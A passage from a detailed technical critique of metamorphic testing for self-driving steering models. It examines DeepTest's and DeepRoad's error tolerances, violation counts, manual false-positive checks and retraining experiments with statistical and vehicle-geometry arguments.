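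The code is also evidence against the 25-degree scale. The script that prepares one of the test drives copies `steering_wheel_angle` from the car's log and saves it unchanged. The accuracy scripts compare predictions with the saved values, and no step divides the labels by 25.

ROS, a widely used set of robotics software, has a field of the same name in *SteeringReport*, a message format for cars that a computer can steer. That field records the angle of the steering wheel in radians (one radian is about 57.3 degrees). Udacity's car probably used this format or a similar one, although the matching name doesn't prove it. *Controlling Steering Angle for Cooperative Self-driving Vehicles* (Valiente, Zaman and colleagues, 2019) also treats the Udacity labels as steering wheel angles in radians. Its histogram shows only the angles between −1 and 1 radians, which suggests that some lie outside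 that range. If some do, 1 can't be the car's maximum.

A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. Ul Haq and colleagues put the driver's wavering on straight road at up to about 3 degrees, which equals 0.12 units. If a car with 2.8 meters between its axles held its front wheels at 3 degrees, it would follow a circle with a radius of about 53 meters. No ordinary car could do that at 25 meters per second, a typical highway speed, without skidding. If 0.12 is instead in radians at the steering wheel, it is about 7 degrees there. With a typical steering ratio of 15 to 1, the front wheels then turn by less than half a degree and the radius is about 350 meters, which is a believable amount of wavering.

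DeepTest's tolerance for Chauffeur at $\lambda = 5$ thus has four possible values:

| | One unit is 25 degrees at the front wheels | One unit is 1 radian at the steering wheel |
|---|---|---|
| The error figure is an MSE of 0.06 | 13.7 degrees | 31 degrees, or about 2.1 at the front wheels |
| The error figure is an RMSE of 0.058 | 3.2 degrees | 7.4 degrees, or about 0.5 at the front wheels |

The right-hand column is more likely. Choosing between its two rows is harder because the code doesn't show which figure the team multiplied by $\lambda$. The README names a folder for the metamorphic tests, but a text listing of the project shows no files in it. The team may have computed a true MSE for this step or reused the mislabeled RMSE. The values it tried for $\varepsilon$, from 0.01 to 0.05, seem reasonable next to 0.06 but oddly large next to 0.0034, which is weak evidence that it had the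 larger figure in mind.

DeepRoad has a similar gap. It states its bounds in degrees but doesn't explain how Zhang and colleagues converted the models' outputs. A bound of 10 degrees is 0.4 units if they multiplied by 25, but 0.17 units if they converted from radians. A change of 0.17 units moves the front wheels by about 0.7 degrees.

The sources differ on whether positive angles mean left or right, but this doesn't affect either rule because neither depends on the sign of the difference.

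### Two cases on which the rules disagree

The two rules would measure different things even if everyone used the same units. If $e_0$ is the model's error on the seed image and $e_1$ is its error on the transformed one, both measured from the driver's angle, then DeepTest limits $|e_1|$, while DeepRoad limits $|e_1 - e_0|$. The driver's angle cancels out in DeepRoad's difference.

Here are two invented cases on a straight road, where the driver steers at 0 degrees. They use DeepRoad's strictest bound and the 13.7-degree interpretation of DeepTest's tolerance.

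| Prediction on seed image | Prediction on transformed image | DeepTest (13.7 degrees from driver) | DeepRoad (10 degrees apart) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 degrees | 15 degrees | Violation | Pass |
| −6 degrees | 6 degrees | Pass | Violation |

In the first case, the model already steered badly without rain, and adding rain changed its prediction by only 3 degrees. DeepTest counts this as an error in the rain, although it is an accuracy problem that an ordinary test would have found. In the second case, rain changed the prediction by 12 degrees, from one side of the road to the other. DeepTest misses this because the new prediction is no farther from the driver's angle than the old one.

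The second disagreement depends on the units. At a tolerance of 3.2 degrees, DeepTest would flag the 6-degree prediction as well. It would also flag the seed image, which again shows that the fault was there from the start.

A tester with labels can apply both checks. If the seed image passes, the transformed image fails and the two predictions are far apart, that is much better evidence of a weakness in rain than failing either check alone.

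### Tolerances based on the lane

None of these tolerances says whether the car would stay on the road. A tester can work backward from that requirement. If a car travels at speed $v$ with its front wheels turned by an unwanted angle $\delta$, then after $t$ seconds it has moved sideways by about

$$y \approx \frac{v^2 t^2 \tan\delta}{2L}$$

where $L$ is the distance between the axles. Solving for the angle gives the largest error that keeps the car within a sideways distance $y$:

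$$\delta_{max} = \arctan\left(\frac{2Ly}{v^2 t^2}\right)$$

Ul Haq and colleagues treat a car as having left its lane once it is 1.5 meters from the lane's center. With that distance, an error lasting one second and 2.8 meters between the axles, the limits are:

| Speed | Largest error at the front wheels | At the steering wheel (ratio 15 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 4.8 degrees | 72 degrees |
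| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 2.1 degrees | 32 degrees |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 0.8 degrees | 12 degrees |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 0.5 degrees | 8 degrees |

Because the speed is squared, one tolerance cannot suit both a side street and a highway. The Udacity recordings include the car's speed, and DeepTest's script already reads it to drop slow frames, so a tester could compute a separate limit for each image.

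By this standard, 13.7 degrees at the front wheels is too large to be a meaningful tolerance. At 15 meters per second, the formula predicts that the car would leave its lane in 0.4 seconds, and a real car would skid first. With an error of 3.2 degrees, it would take 0.8 seconds. The likelier interpretations, in which the values are in radians, give errors of 2.1 degrees and 0.5 degrees, which would take about 1 second and 2 seconds. DeepTest's rule may therefore have been much more sensible than its stated units suggest.

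The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that an error lasts one second. NVIDIA's engineers trained DAVE-2 to return to its lane within two seconds, and the limit for an error lasting that long is about a quarter as large. They also counted a car one meter from the center as too far off, which lowers the limits by another third.

How long an error lasts also matters. At 20 frames per second, one bad prediction lasts a twentieth of a second. Even a 13.7-degree error moves the car only about 2 centimeters in that time, though it also leaves the car pointing slightly off course. A steady 1-degree error would pass both DeepTest's 13.7-degree rule and DeepRoad's 10-degree rule, but at 15 meters per second it carries the car out of its lane in about a second and a half unless the model corrects itself. Ul Haq and colleagues found in closed-loop tests that small errors do build up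 this way.

It would therefore make more sense to compare the limit with the signed deviation averaged over a second of driving. Brief flickers to the left and right would mostly cancel out, while a steady pull to one side would remain in the average.

### Tolerances based on human drivers

A second approach is to allow a model as much variation as careful drivers show. The only figure from the Udacity drives comes from Ul Haq and colleagues, who saw the steering angle waver by up to about 0.12 units in the test recording. This happens to be close to the 0.13 units that DeepTest's rule allows Chauffeur, if the team computed it with a true MSE. But the recording covers one driver on one trip, so it is weak evidence of how differently two good drivers take the same bend.

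To base the tolerance on human driving, a tester would record many drivers on the same road at similar speeds and calculate the spread of their steering angles at each point. If 95% of them steered between 4 and 6 degrees at some point on a bend, a prediction of 5.5 degrees would pass there and one of 8 would fail. The tolerance would be narrower where the road gives drivers less room to vary their steering.

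The correct angle depends on where the car is. A driver near the left edge of the lane steers right, for example, so much of the spread between drivers would come from their positions rather than their judgment. A simulator avoids this problem by placing every driver at the same point, facing the same way. The test could follow the design of the Mechanical Turk experiments by Hu, Salay and colleagues. Some drivers would see the original view and others the rainy one, and the tester would look for the amount of rain at which the two groups begin to steer differently.

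Measuring how people steer in sun and snow would test both the metamorphic relation and the tolerance. If drivers steer differently in snow, the tester should compare the model's steering in snow with theirs, not with its own steering in sun. Variation among drivers doesn't establish a safe limit, however, because some of them may be careless. A cautious tester would use either that variation or the limit from lane geometry, whichever is smaller. On a fast road, the lane limit could be the smaller one.

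### Tests over many frames

The tester can also check whether a transformation changes the model's steering over a whole drive, instead of judging each image separately. Tian and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the MSE on the images that broke their rule (0.41) and the MSE on the matching originals (0.035). But they had selected those altered images because their errors were large, so a difference was almost guaranteed. A fair comparison would include every altered image, whether or not it broke the rule.

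For each seed image, let $d_i$ be the prediction on the transformed image minus the prediction on the original. The average of these differences shows whether rain pulls the steering to one side. Its uncertainty depends on the number of independent observations, and video frames are far from independent, since each is nearly a copy of the one before. If the differences in neighboring frames have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ frames are worth only about

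$$n_{eff} = n \cdot \frac{1 - \rho}{1 + \rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.98, the 5,614 frames of the Udacity test drive count as about 57.

Suppose that rain shifts the front wheels by 0.5 degrees on average, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. Treating all 5,614 frames as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.45 to 0.55 degrees. With 57 independent observations, the interval runs from about 0 to 1.0 degrees. Lane geometry sets a limit of 0.8 degrees at 25 meters per second. The first interval lies entirely below that limit, so a tester who relied on it would pass the model at that speed too early. The second interval, which is the correct one, includes the limit, so the tester needs more driving before deciding.

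The example also shows why statistical significance can't replace a tolerance. With enough data, even a shift of a hundredth of a degree, which no passenger would notice, becomes statistically significant. The tester needs to set a limit on grounds other than statistics, and should pass the model only if the whole interval lies within it.

An average over a full drive can also hide errors that cancel. If rain makes a model steer too sharply on both left and right bends, the average shift may be zero. Counting failures avoids this. The tester divides the drive into one-second stretches and compares the model's angles with the driver's to mark each stretch as a pass or a failure, once for the original images and once for the rainy ones. McNemar's test then uses only the stretches where the two results differ, which excludes failures that occur with both sets of images. If 60 stretches fail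 only with the rainy images and 20 fail only with the original ones, chance is an unlikely explanation, because the split should be close to even if rain has no effect. Neighboring stretches can fail together, so the tester should count one long failure on the same bend only once.

Without labels, the tester can use a change that should be harmless as a baseline. When Ul Haq and colleagues turned the Udacity test images from color to gray, their three models' predictions moved by no more than 0.006 degrees on average, on the 25-degree scale. If rain moves them by 2 degrees, the models are reacting to the rain and not merely to changed pixels. Whether 2 degrees is dangerous still depends on the car's speed and how long the error lasts.

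## How many errors were reported, and how many were real?

DeepTest reported 6,339 violations across three models, and DeepRoad reported 23,453 at its strictest bound. Most of DeepTest's violations came from one model in artificial fog, and most of DeepRoad's came from one model that seems to have failed completely. Some of these violations probably reveal real weaknesses, but there are far fewer separate weaknesses than violations. Neither team tested whether any of the violations would have made a car leave its lane.

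### DeepTest's 6,339 violations

The total is for λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, the settings that Tian and colleagues report in the most detail. A dash means they list no violations.

| Transformation | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 3 | 27 | 11 | 41 |
| Brightness | 97 | 32 | 15 | 144 |
| Contrast | 31 | 12 | – | 43 |
| Translation | 21 | 35 | – | 56 |
| Shear | – | – | 23 | 23 |
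| Rotation | – | 13 | – | 13 |
| Scaling | – | 10 | – | 10 |
| All simple transformations | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 |
| Guided search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 |
| Total | 1,092 | 393 | 4,854 | 6,339 |

Rambo's 4,112 violations in fog make up 65% of the total of 6,339. Adding Rambo's violations in the guided search and Chauffeur's in rain brings the share to 86%. Tian and colleagues swapped the rain and fog counts in their text, which attributes 4,448 violations to rain and 741 to fog. Both of their tables have the larger number under fog. The text also gives 821 violations for the guided search, but the total requires 820.

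Rambo may have done so badly in fog and so well in rain because it works on the differences between frames. A haze over every frame makes light and dark areas more alike, which shrinks those differences. Rain lines drawn in the same places on each frame would mostly cancel out. Tian and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their contrast tests only raised contrast, so they could not reveal the problem. Real fog also lowers contrast, so if the explanation is right, many of the 4,112 violations point to a real weakness.

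Epoch had the fewest violations, but it was also the least accurate of the three models and so had the widest tolerance. Its low count is therefore not evidence that it handles bad weather best.

### How the count changes with the thresholds

The number of violations depends heavily on λ, which sets the tolerance. The simple transformations in this table are those that passed the filter at ε = 0.03.

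| λ | Simple | Fog | Rain | Guided search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 | 39,690 |
| 2 | 6,778 | 6,503 | 2,650 | 1,026 | 16,957 |
| 3 | 2,414 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 | 10,279 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 | 6,339 |
| 7 | 89 | 3,732 | 287 | 721 | 4,829 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 | 3,464 |

Simple transformations produce 59% of all violations at λ = 1 and almost none at λ = 10, where fog accounts for 81%. The choice of λ therefore affects both how many errors are reported and which weakness looks most serious.

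The table also shows roughly how large the errors were. Raising λ from 5 to 10 widens the permitted angle by only 41%, because the tolerance grows with the square root of λ. This removes 99% of the simple violations and 91% of those in rain, so nearly all of them exceeded the original tolerance by less than 41%. It removes only 37% of the fog violations and 27% of those from the guided search. Chauffeur and Epoch together had 336 fog violations at λ = 5 and can't have more at λ = 10, so at least 2,465 of the 2,801 fog violations that remain came from Rambo.

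The filter on average error also affects the count, with simple violations at λ = 5 rising from 95 at ε = 0.01 to 641 at ε = 0.05. One entry in the published table must be wrong. At ε = 0.05, Tian and colleagues list 3,376 simple violations for λ = 3 and 4,884 for λ = 4, but a higher λ means a wider tolerance, which can't produce more violations. The fog entry in the λ = 4 row is also 4,884, so they probably copied it into the wrong column.

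### Out of how many tests?

A count of violations is hard to interpret without the number of tests. Among the fog, rain and guided-search tests, Tian and colleagues report the number of images only for the guided search. In their coverage experiment, that search kept 254 images for Chauffeur, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo. If they used the same images to look for errors, the violation rates were 35%, 29% and 77%. Such high rates would not be surprising, because the search adds one distortion on top of another.

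Rambo failed on 4,112 foggy images, so the team must have tested it on at least that many. If the team ran all three models on the same images, Chauffeur failed on at most 5% of them and Epoch on at most 3%.

If there were as many rainy images as foggy ones, the violation rates in rain were at most 16% for Chauffeur, 1.6% for Epoch and 0.7% for Rambo. A model with normally distributed errors would break the rule on about 2.5% of its original, sunny images at λ = 5. Epoch's and Rambo's violations in rain may therefore not be caused by the rain, at least if the team computed the tolerance from a true MSE. Tian and colleagues don't report how often the models broke the rule on the original images.

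A similar estimate isn't possible for images made with the simple transformations. Tian and colleagues made 70,000 of these images for one coverage experiment and 7,000 for another, but they don't say how many they searched for errors or which settings the filter discarded.

### The manual check for false positives

Tian and colleagues also checked the reported errors by hand and found 130 false positives, or 2%. The table shows how many violations they rejected in each group.

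| Model | Simple | Guided search | Rain | Fog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | 5 of 152 | 3 of 89 | 12 of 650 | 6 of 201 | 26 of 1,092 |
| Epoch | 14 of 129 | 0 of 65 | 0 of 64 | 0 of 135 | 14 of 393 |
| Rambo | 8 of 49 | 43 of 666 | 11 of 27 | 28 of 4,112 | 90 of 4,854 |
| Total | 27 of 330 | 46 of 820 | 23 of 741 | 34 of 4,448 | 130 of 6,339 |

The overall rejection rate is low mainly because the team rejected less than 1% of Rambo's fog violations. Without those violations, the rate is about 5%. The rate for simple transformations is 8%, and the rate for Rambo in rain is 41% (11 of 27 violations).

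The four people who wrote the paper were the only judges. They had built the tool and presumably knew that every image they saw was a reported error. They agreed on the false positives together, so there is no record of how often they disagreed at first. They give no rule for deciding when a steering angle is safe. That is hard to judge from a still picture because it depends on the car's speed and on what the model does next. Tian and colleagues call the check subjective and approximate.

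The two published examples of false positives are an image shifted by 50 pixels, tested on Epoch, and a sheared image, tested on Rambo. In both cases the model's steering angle was safe even though it differed from the driver's. This is expected because shifting or shearing an image can change the correct angle. However, the paper's examples of real errors include an image shifted by 40 pixels. Translation, shear, rotation and scaling account for 102 of the 330 violations found with simple transformations. Even if all 27 false positives among the 330 came from these four, the team still accepted the other 75 as errors.

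The team also accepted 774 of the 820 violations from the guided search. Harel-Canada and colleagues later got completely white images from DeepTest's public code. If the guided search had produced many images like those, the team should have rejected more than 46 violations.

In later studies, outside judges were much less likely to accept reported violations as real errors. The licensed drivers who assessed *AutoMT* found the model's behavior reasonable in about a third of the violations, and the raters in the study by Deng and colleagues gave most violations high scores for reasonableness. Those tests used other models and often concerned speed, so their rates don't apply to DeepTest, but they suggest that a false positive rate of 2% is too low to accept without independent judges.

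### DeepRoad's counts

Zhang and colleagues report these numbers of violations at their four bounds.

| Weather | Model | 10 degrees | 20 degrees | 30 degrees | 40 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
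| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

Autumn accounts for 72% of all violations at 10 degrees and 95% at 40 degrees. Zhang and colleagues do not report checking any of the violations for false positives.

The seed images came from two highway drives, one of 15,212 frames and one of 5,614, but the paper doesn't specify which drive the team used for which weather. Autumn had more violations in snow than the shorter drive has frames, so the snow tests must have included the longer drive. Autumn failed on 76% of the snowy frames if the team used only the longer drive, and on 56% if it used both. Its 5,279 violations in rain would be 94% of the frames in the shorter drive, 35% of those in the longer one, or 25% of those in both. Snow and rain may have been tested on different numbers of frames, so the counts can't show which is harder for a model.

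Autumn's count in rain is the same at every bound, so rain changed each of its predictions either by at most 10 degrees or by more than 40. A model that only became less accurate in rain would produce some changes between those values, as Chauffeur did. The lack of such changes suggests that Autumn, or the software preparing its input, stopped working properly on the frames with the large changes.

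Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn did badly because it is a plain CNN that does not use the history of the drive. This is only partly true, since Autumn computes optical flow between frames. The comparison also includes very few models. Chauffeur uses history and did better than Autumn, but Rwightman did best and its design is unpublished.

DeepRoad translated each frame separately, so flicker between frames could also have corrupted the optical flow. Autumn would then have received false motion across the entire picture, unlike anything in its training data. This would explain a sudden breakdown better than a lack of history does, but it is untested. Zhang and colleagues could have tested it by comparing the optical flow before and after translation, or by running Autumn on real video of rain.

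Simulator tests, in which the scenery stays consistent between frames, provide some indirect evidence. Ul Haq and colleagues ran Autumn in 90 simulated scenarios with sunny, rainy or snowy weather, and its average error was below 2.5 degrees in 53 of them. If the three kinds of weather were about equally common, a model that failed in all rain and snow should have reached that error in about 60 scenarios, but Autumn did so in only 37. This slightly favors the optical-flow explanation, though the simulated weather may have been milder than DeepRoad's.

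Rwightman's low error counts also do not necessarily mean that it drives better. Zhang and colleagues regard DeepRoad as a way to compare the robustness of models, and Rwightman comes first by that measure, but it ranked below Autumn and Chauffeur in the Udacity challenge. A model that reacts weakly to everything in the image, including bends, would also change its prediction very little when the weather changes.

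### Why a violation is not a separate fault

In ordinary software, a fault is a mistake in the program, and one fault can cause any number of wrong outputs. In 1998, Chen and colleagues described an equation solver that could fail on many systems of equations because of one mistake in its pivot step. All of those failures would count as one bug.

Road video inflates the violation count in the same way. At 20 frames per second and a highway speed of 25 meters per second, the car moves only 1.25 meters between frames, so neighboring images are almost identical. If Rambo can't handle artificial fog, it will fail on frame after frame. Its 4,112 violations correspond to less than three and a half minutes of video. If the camera had recorded 10 frames per second, the count would have been about half as large for the same model.

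Testing each transformation at several settings adds more duplicates. A model that fails when an image is brightened by 60 will often also fail at 70, 80, 90 and 100, so one image can produce five violations. Chauffeur's 97 brightness violations could come from as few as 10 seed images. Tian and colleagues label the counts for each model as unique erroneous behaviors, but they don't define "unique".

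A single fault is harder to define in a neural network, because there is no wrong line of code. A practical definition is a group of violations that one change would remove, such as adding foggy images to the training data or correcting a preprocessing step. DeepTest's 6,339 violations fall into 22 combinations of a model and a type of test, and some of those combinations may share a cause. The number of faults could be closer to a dozen than to thousands, although a single combination could also contain several faults, such as one on bends and another under bridges.

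Testers could make their counts more informative by grouping consecutive violations into episodes. Suppose two models each have 600 violations. One fails throughout a 30-second stretch, while the other fails for half a second at 60 different places. The first model probably has one problem, tied to something on that stretch of road, and the second may have several. Neither DeepTest nor DeepRoad reports episodes, so readers can't distinguish between these cases from the published totals. Readers also can't use the totals to judge which tool is better at finding faults, because the two teams used different models, rules and numbers of images.

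### What a violation says about driving

Large offline errors reliably indicate safety violations, but many violations occur without them. Ul Haq and colleagues tested Autumn, Chauffeur and a third Udacity model, Komanda, both offline and in closed loop in the same 90 simulated scenarios. They counted an offline error as large if it averaged at least 2.5 degrees over the scenario, and a safety violation if the car strayed about a meter or more from the lane center. Of 76 large offline errors, 74 were accompanied by a safety violation. The other two were borderline cases on short roads, where the car would have strayed farther had the road continued. But 150 of the 224 safety violations occurred without a large offline error. In one scenario, every prediction was within 1 degree of the correct angle, but the errors added up and the car ended more than 1.5 meters off center. The 2.5-degree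 limit was also lenient. It was based on a car pointing 2.5 degrees off course at 30 km/h for 2.7 seconds, which moves it a meter sideways. Holding the front wheels at that angle for as long would move it about 4 meters. Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving the limit does not change their conclusion.

| Offline error | Closed-loop result | Autumn | Chauffeur | Komanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
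| Large | Safety violation | 36 | 15 | 23 |
| Large | Safe | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Small | Safety violation | 40 | 57 | 53 |
| Small | Safe | 13 | 18 | 13 |

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, argue that offline tests miss so many failures because they average errors over a whole scenario, which includes long stretches of good driving. They replicated the first version of the study, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019). They trained the Autumn and Chauffeur designs to steer a small radio-controlled car and its simulated twin, then corrupted the camera images until the car left the track. In the simulator, offline testing missed 2 of 36 failures when they measured only the three seconds before each failure. When they averaged over the whole run, it missed 20 according to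 their table, or 26 according to their text. On the physical car, the three-second measurement also missed 2 of 36 failures, by the paper's totals, but it raised a false alarm in 9 of 36 cases without a failure. Some false alarms occurred because the model drove safely but differently from the human, for example by turning into a bend a few frames earlier. The method can't replace closed-loop testing, because a tester learns which three seconds to examine only after the car has left the track. Both studies also averaged errors over at least several seconds, whereas DeepTest and DeepRoad count single frames. A run of violations in the same direction that lasts for seconds is therefore a credible warning, but neither study shows that one isolated violation is dangerous.

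## Does retraining on the altered images make a model better?

Retraining a model on altered images usually reduces its errors on similar images. This doesn't show that the model would steer better in real rain, because it may only have learned to ignore one artificial effect. DeepTest's retraining experiment can't tell us which happened. Later researchers tested retrained models on distortions or simulated weather that weren't in the training images, and still found sizable gains.

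### DeepTest's experiment

Tian and colleagues retrained only Epoch. They added fog and rain to the frames of one Udacity drive, then combined a random 66% of the altered images with Epoch's original training data, which came from different recordings. They compared the original and retrained models on the other 34% and on the unaltered versions of those images.

| Test images | Error before | Error after | Reduction |
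|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.10 | 0.09 | 10% |
| Fog | 0.18 | 0.10 | 44% |
| Rain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 46% |

The team's claim that retraining can improve accuracy by up to 46% comes from the result for rain. The reported errors are probably RMSEs mislabeled as MSE, like the team's other accuracy figures. If so, the mean squared error in rain fell by 71%, and the 46% figure understates the gain. Tian and colleagues don't report how many of Epoch's violations in rain and fog remained after retraining.

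A random split is a poor way to divide video because neighboring frames are nearly identical. If the team used every frame, a test image had an 88% chance that the frame just before or after it was in the retraining set with the same weather effect. Epoch could therefore have done well by memorizing the angles for this stretch of road. One sign of this is that, after retraining, Epoch's error was lower in artificial rain (0.07) than on unaltered frames (0.09), although rain should make the road harder to see. The model may have done better in rain because the retraining images showed this road only in rain and fog. To rule out memorization, the team could have retrained on one road and tested on another.

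Extra training may also have helped, regardless of what the images showed. The team's copy of Epoch was less accurate than the original, so it probably had room to improve. A control would be a second copy retrained on the same number of unaltered frames from the same drive. If the copy retrained on rainy images did better in rain than this control, the difference would be due to the rainy images.

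The retraining and test images also had the same Photoshop effects. Samuel Dodge and Lina Karam found in 2017 that tuning a network to one kind of image degradation can leave it poor at others. A stronger experiment would retrain with one type of artificial rain, test with another, and then test on a real drive in the rain with the driver's steering logged by computer. It would also include Chauffeur and especially Rambo, which did so badly in fog that it had far more to gain than Epoch.

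Zhang and colleagues report no retraining in their DeepRoad preprint, although they cite DeepTest and DeepXplore as evidence that adding failed tests to the training data improves driving models.

Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, did retrain models on images from a GAN. They trained a CycleGAN to add fog that would shift a particular steering model's prediction by at least 0.5 radians (29 degrees). After they retrained the model on foggy images, the average change in steering angle caused by the fog fell from 1.81 to 0.17 radians. For a second model, it fell from 1.88 to 0.20.

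These drops are much larger than DeepTest's, but the test favors the retrained models because the generator had been trained to fool the old versions. A stricter test would train a new generator against the retrained models. Machiraju and Balasubramanian also don't report accuracy on clear images after retraining, so the models may have become less responsive to bends in the road as well as to fog.

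### A benchmark of 32 distortions

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, tested many more alterations, both offline and in closed loop. Their search for research papers returned 2,943 matches, which they read in order of rank until ten in a row added nothing new. This gave them 38 types of perturbation, or deliberate image distortion, of which they kept 32.

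Three of the six alterations the team excluded were geometric. Rotation can turn the road upside down, shear can push part of it out of the picture, and reflection adds a flipped copy of the scene. The team argued that even a person might not be able to choose a valid driving command from such images. They excluded CycleGAN because it works only on images similar to its training data, and style transfer because it exaggerates textures and colors. They excluded the sixth, zoom blur, because it took 96 milliseconds per image, and a simulator running at 30 frames per second allows only 33.

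The paper keeps sideways shifts and enlargement for its driving tests, although elsewhere it criticizes DeepTest's shifts as unrealistic. Both changes can alter the correct steering angle, so some of the failures they cause may not reflect faults in the model.

The team increased the strength of each perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene. They took the last understandable level as the maximum and divided the range into five equal steps. Like Hu and colleagues, they based the limit on human vision, but relied on their own judgment instead of an experiment.

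They tested two systems. One was SegFormer, a segmentation model, which labels every pixel as road, vehicle or another class. They ran it on Virtual KITTI, a set of computer-generated driving scenes with a correct label for each pixel. They scored it by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. A perfect score is 1.

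The second system was a version of DAVE-2 that controls both steering and speed. It drove in the Udacity simulator and in one for Donkey Car, a small radio-controlled car, with a separately trained model for each. A run failed if the car left its lane or took longer than 200 seconds. This criterion needs no tolerance for the steering angle, because the simulator shows how each error affects the car's driving.

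Without perturbations, both cars completed all ten test roads. Each perturbation then had 50 runs per simulator, one at each of five strengths on each road. The table shows some of the results.

| Perturbation | SegFormer's average IoU | Failed runs, Udacity | Failed runs, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0% | 0% |
| Shifted image | – | 80% | 36% |
| False colors | 0.50 | 76% | 18% |
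| Snow filter | 0.64 | 70% | 4% |
| Fog filter | 0.56 | 46% | 10% |
| Phase scrambling | 0.50 | 44% | 54% |
| Higher contrast | 0.66 | 10% | 48% |
| Scattered black and white pixels | 0.41 | 4% | 0% |
| Zigzag lines | 0.66 | 0% | 0% |

Across all the perturbations, 26% of runs failed in the Udacity simulator and 15% in the Donkey Car simulator. Zigzag lines made the steering less smooth but caused no failures in either simulator, which contradicts Lambertenghi and colleagues' conclusion that every perturbation exposed failures.

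The three systems had different weaknesses. Scattered black and white pixels were among the worst distortions for SegFormer but hardly affected the driving models. The snow filter caused 35 failures in one simulator and 2 in the other. The distortions most harmful to one model may therefore not be the best ones for retraining another.

### From ordinary distortions to simulated weather

The same team then tested whether training on these perturbations helps in weather that the simulators themselves generate. They trained SegFormer for one more epoch on altered images from one Virtual KITTI scenario and tested it on another, which avoids the near-duplicates in DeepTest's split.

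SegFormer's IoU rose from 0.385 to 0.650 in rain and from 0.365 to 0.520 in fog. It also rose from 0.663 to 0.718 in clear weather, though the paper's text mistakenly gives the new score as 0.78. It rose by between 0.04 and 0.06 in morning, overcast and sunset scenes.

The experiment had no control model retrained on unaltered images of the extra scenario, so some of the improvement may come from seeing more roads. If the extra roads account for the gain of roughly 0.05 in the easier conditions, and for the same amount in fog and rain, about 0.1 of the gain in fog and 0.2 in rain remains. The rain result is better evidence of transfer because some retraining images had a fog filter, but none had a rain filter.

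For the driving model, DAVE-2, the team used a conventional controller to calculate the correct steering and speed from the route and the car's position. DAVE-2 drove two new roads with perturbed images while the controller recorded the steering and speed it would have used at each moment. The team retrained DAVE-2 on these recordings and tested it in the Udacity simulator on roads with different layouts.

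| Simulated condition | Failed roads before | Failed roads after |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5 | 3 |
| Dawn | 6 | 5 |
| Dark and overcast | 7 | 2 |
| Rain | 8 | 3 |
| Snow | 9 | 3 |
| Moonlight | 11 | 3 |
| Starlight | 11 | 3 |
| Fog | 12 | 6 |

After retraining, failures in the seven altered conditions fell from 64 of 98 runs to 25, counting 14 runs per condition. The paper describes 15 test roads, but nearly all of its percentages match failures out of 14. The exception is the original model's 5% success rate in dark, overcast scenes, which is listed beside 7 failures. Seven failures in 14 runs would be 50%, so a zero is probably missing. The paper's largest reported gain would then be about 36 percentage points instead of 80.

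The improvement is still large, but the perturbed images may not be the only cause. When those images made DAVE-2 drift from its lane, the controller recorded how to steer back. The retraining data therefore included examples of recovering from mistakes, as did the shifted images that Bojarski and colleagues used to train the original DAVE-2. Better recovery would help in any weather. The team could separate the two effects by pushing the car off course without altering the images, then retraining a second copy of the model on those recordings.

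Retraining also made the steering less smooth in seven of the eight conditions. In clear weather, the team's measure of sideways wobble rose from 2.3% to 5.2%. The measure covers only successful runs, and the retrained model completed more roads, so some of the increase may come from difficult roads on which the old model had failed.

### Accuracy on clear images

Training on altered images could make a model worse in good weather, when most driving takes place. Lambertenghi and colleagues' main scores showed no such decline for SegFormer or DAVE-2, but other training methods have caused one.

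Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, tried to avoid the cost by training in two stages. They started with nine basic distortions: blur, noise, lens distortion, and changes to six color and brightness channels. Their method works as follows:

1. Make copies of the training images with each distortion at several strengths.
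2. For each distortion, find the strength at which the current model is least accurate.
3. Train on those nine sets together with the clear images, then repeat the search.
4. Finish by training on clear images alone, and stop if overall accuracy on clear and distorted images starts to fall.

They tested the models on seven effects missing from the training images, including simulated snow, frost and fog. They measured mean accuracy, which is the share of predictions within a set tolerance of the driver's steering angle, averaged over six tolerances. With the DAVE-2 design, average accuracy on these effects rose by 7 to 33 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Their headline figure of 77% is the largest gain in any single test.

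The change on clear images ranged from a loss of 2.6 points on a large Honda dataset to a gain of 20.3 on Waymo's. AugMix, a general method that blends several random alterations of each image, lost 11.4 points on the same Honda data and gained 18.3 on Waymo's. The effect therefore depends heavily on the data as well as the training method.

*AutoJoin* (Villarreal, Poudel and colleagues, 2022), which shares two authors with the previous paper, instead attaches a second network during training that learns to reconstruct the clear image from the steering model's internal features. This encourages the steering model to keep information about the scene and discard the distortion. Training starts with clear images, and the distortions get stronger as the model improves. The team removes the extra network after training, so the finished model runs no slower.

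They compared several methods using the DAVE-2 design. The table gives mean percentage accuracy on clear images and on images with the same kinds of unseen effects that Shen and colleagues used. SullyChen is a collection of recorded drives, and A2D2 is the German dataset that Deng and colleagues also used.

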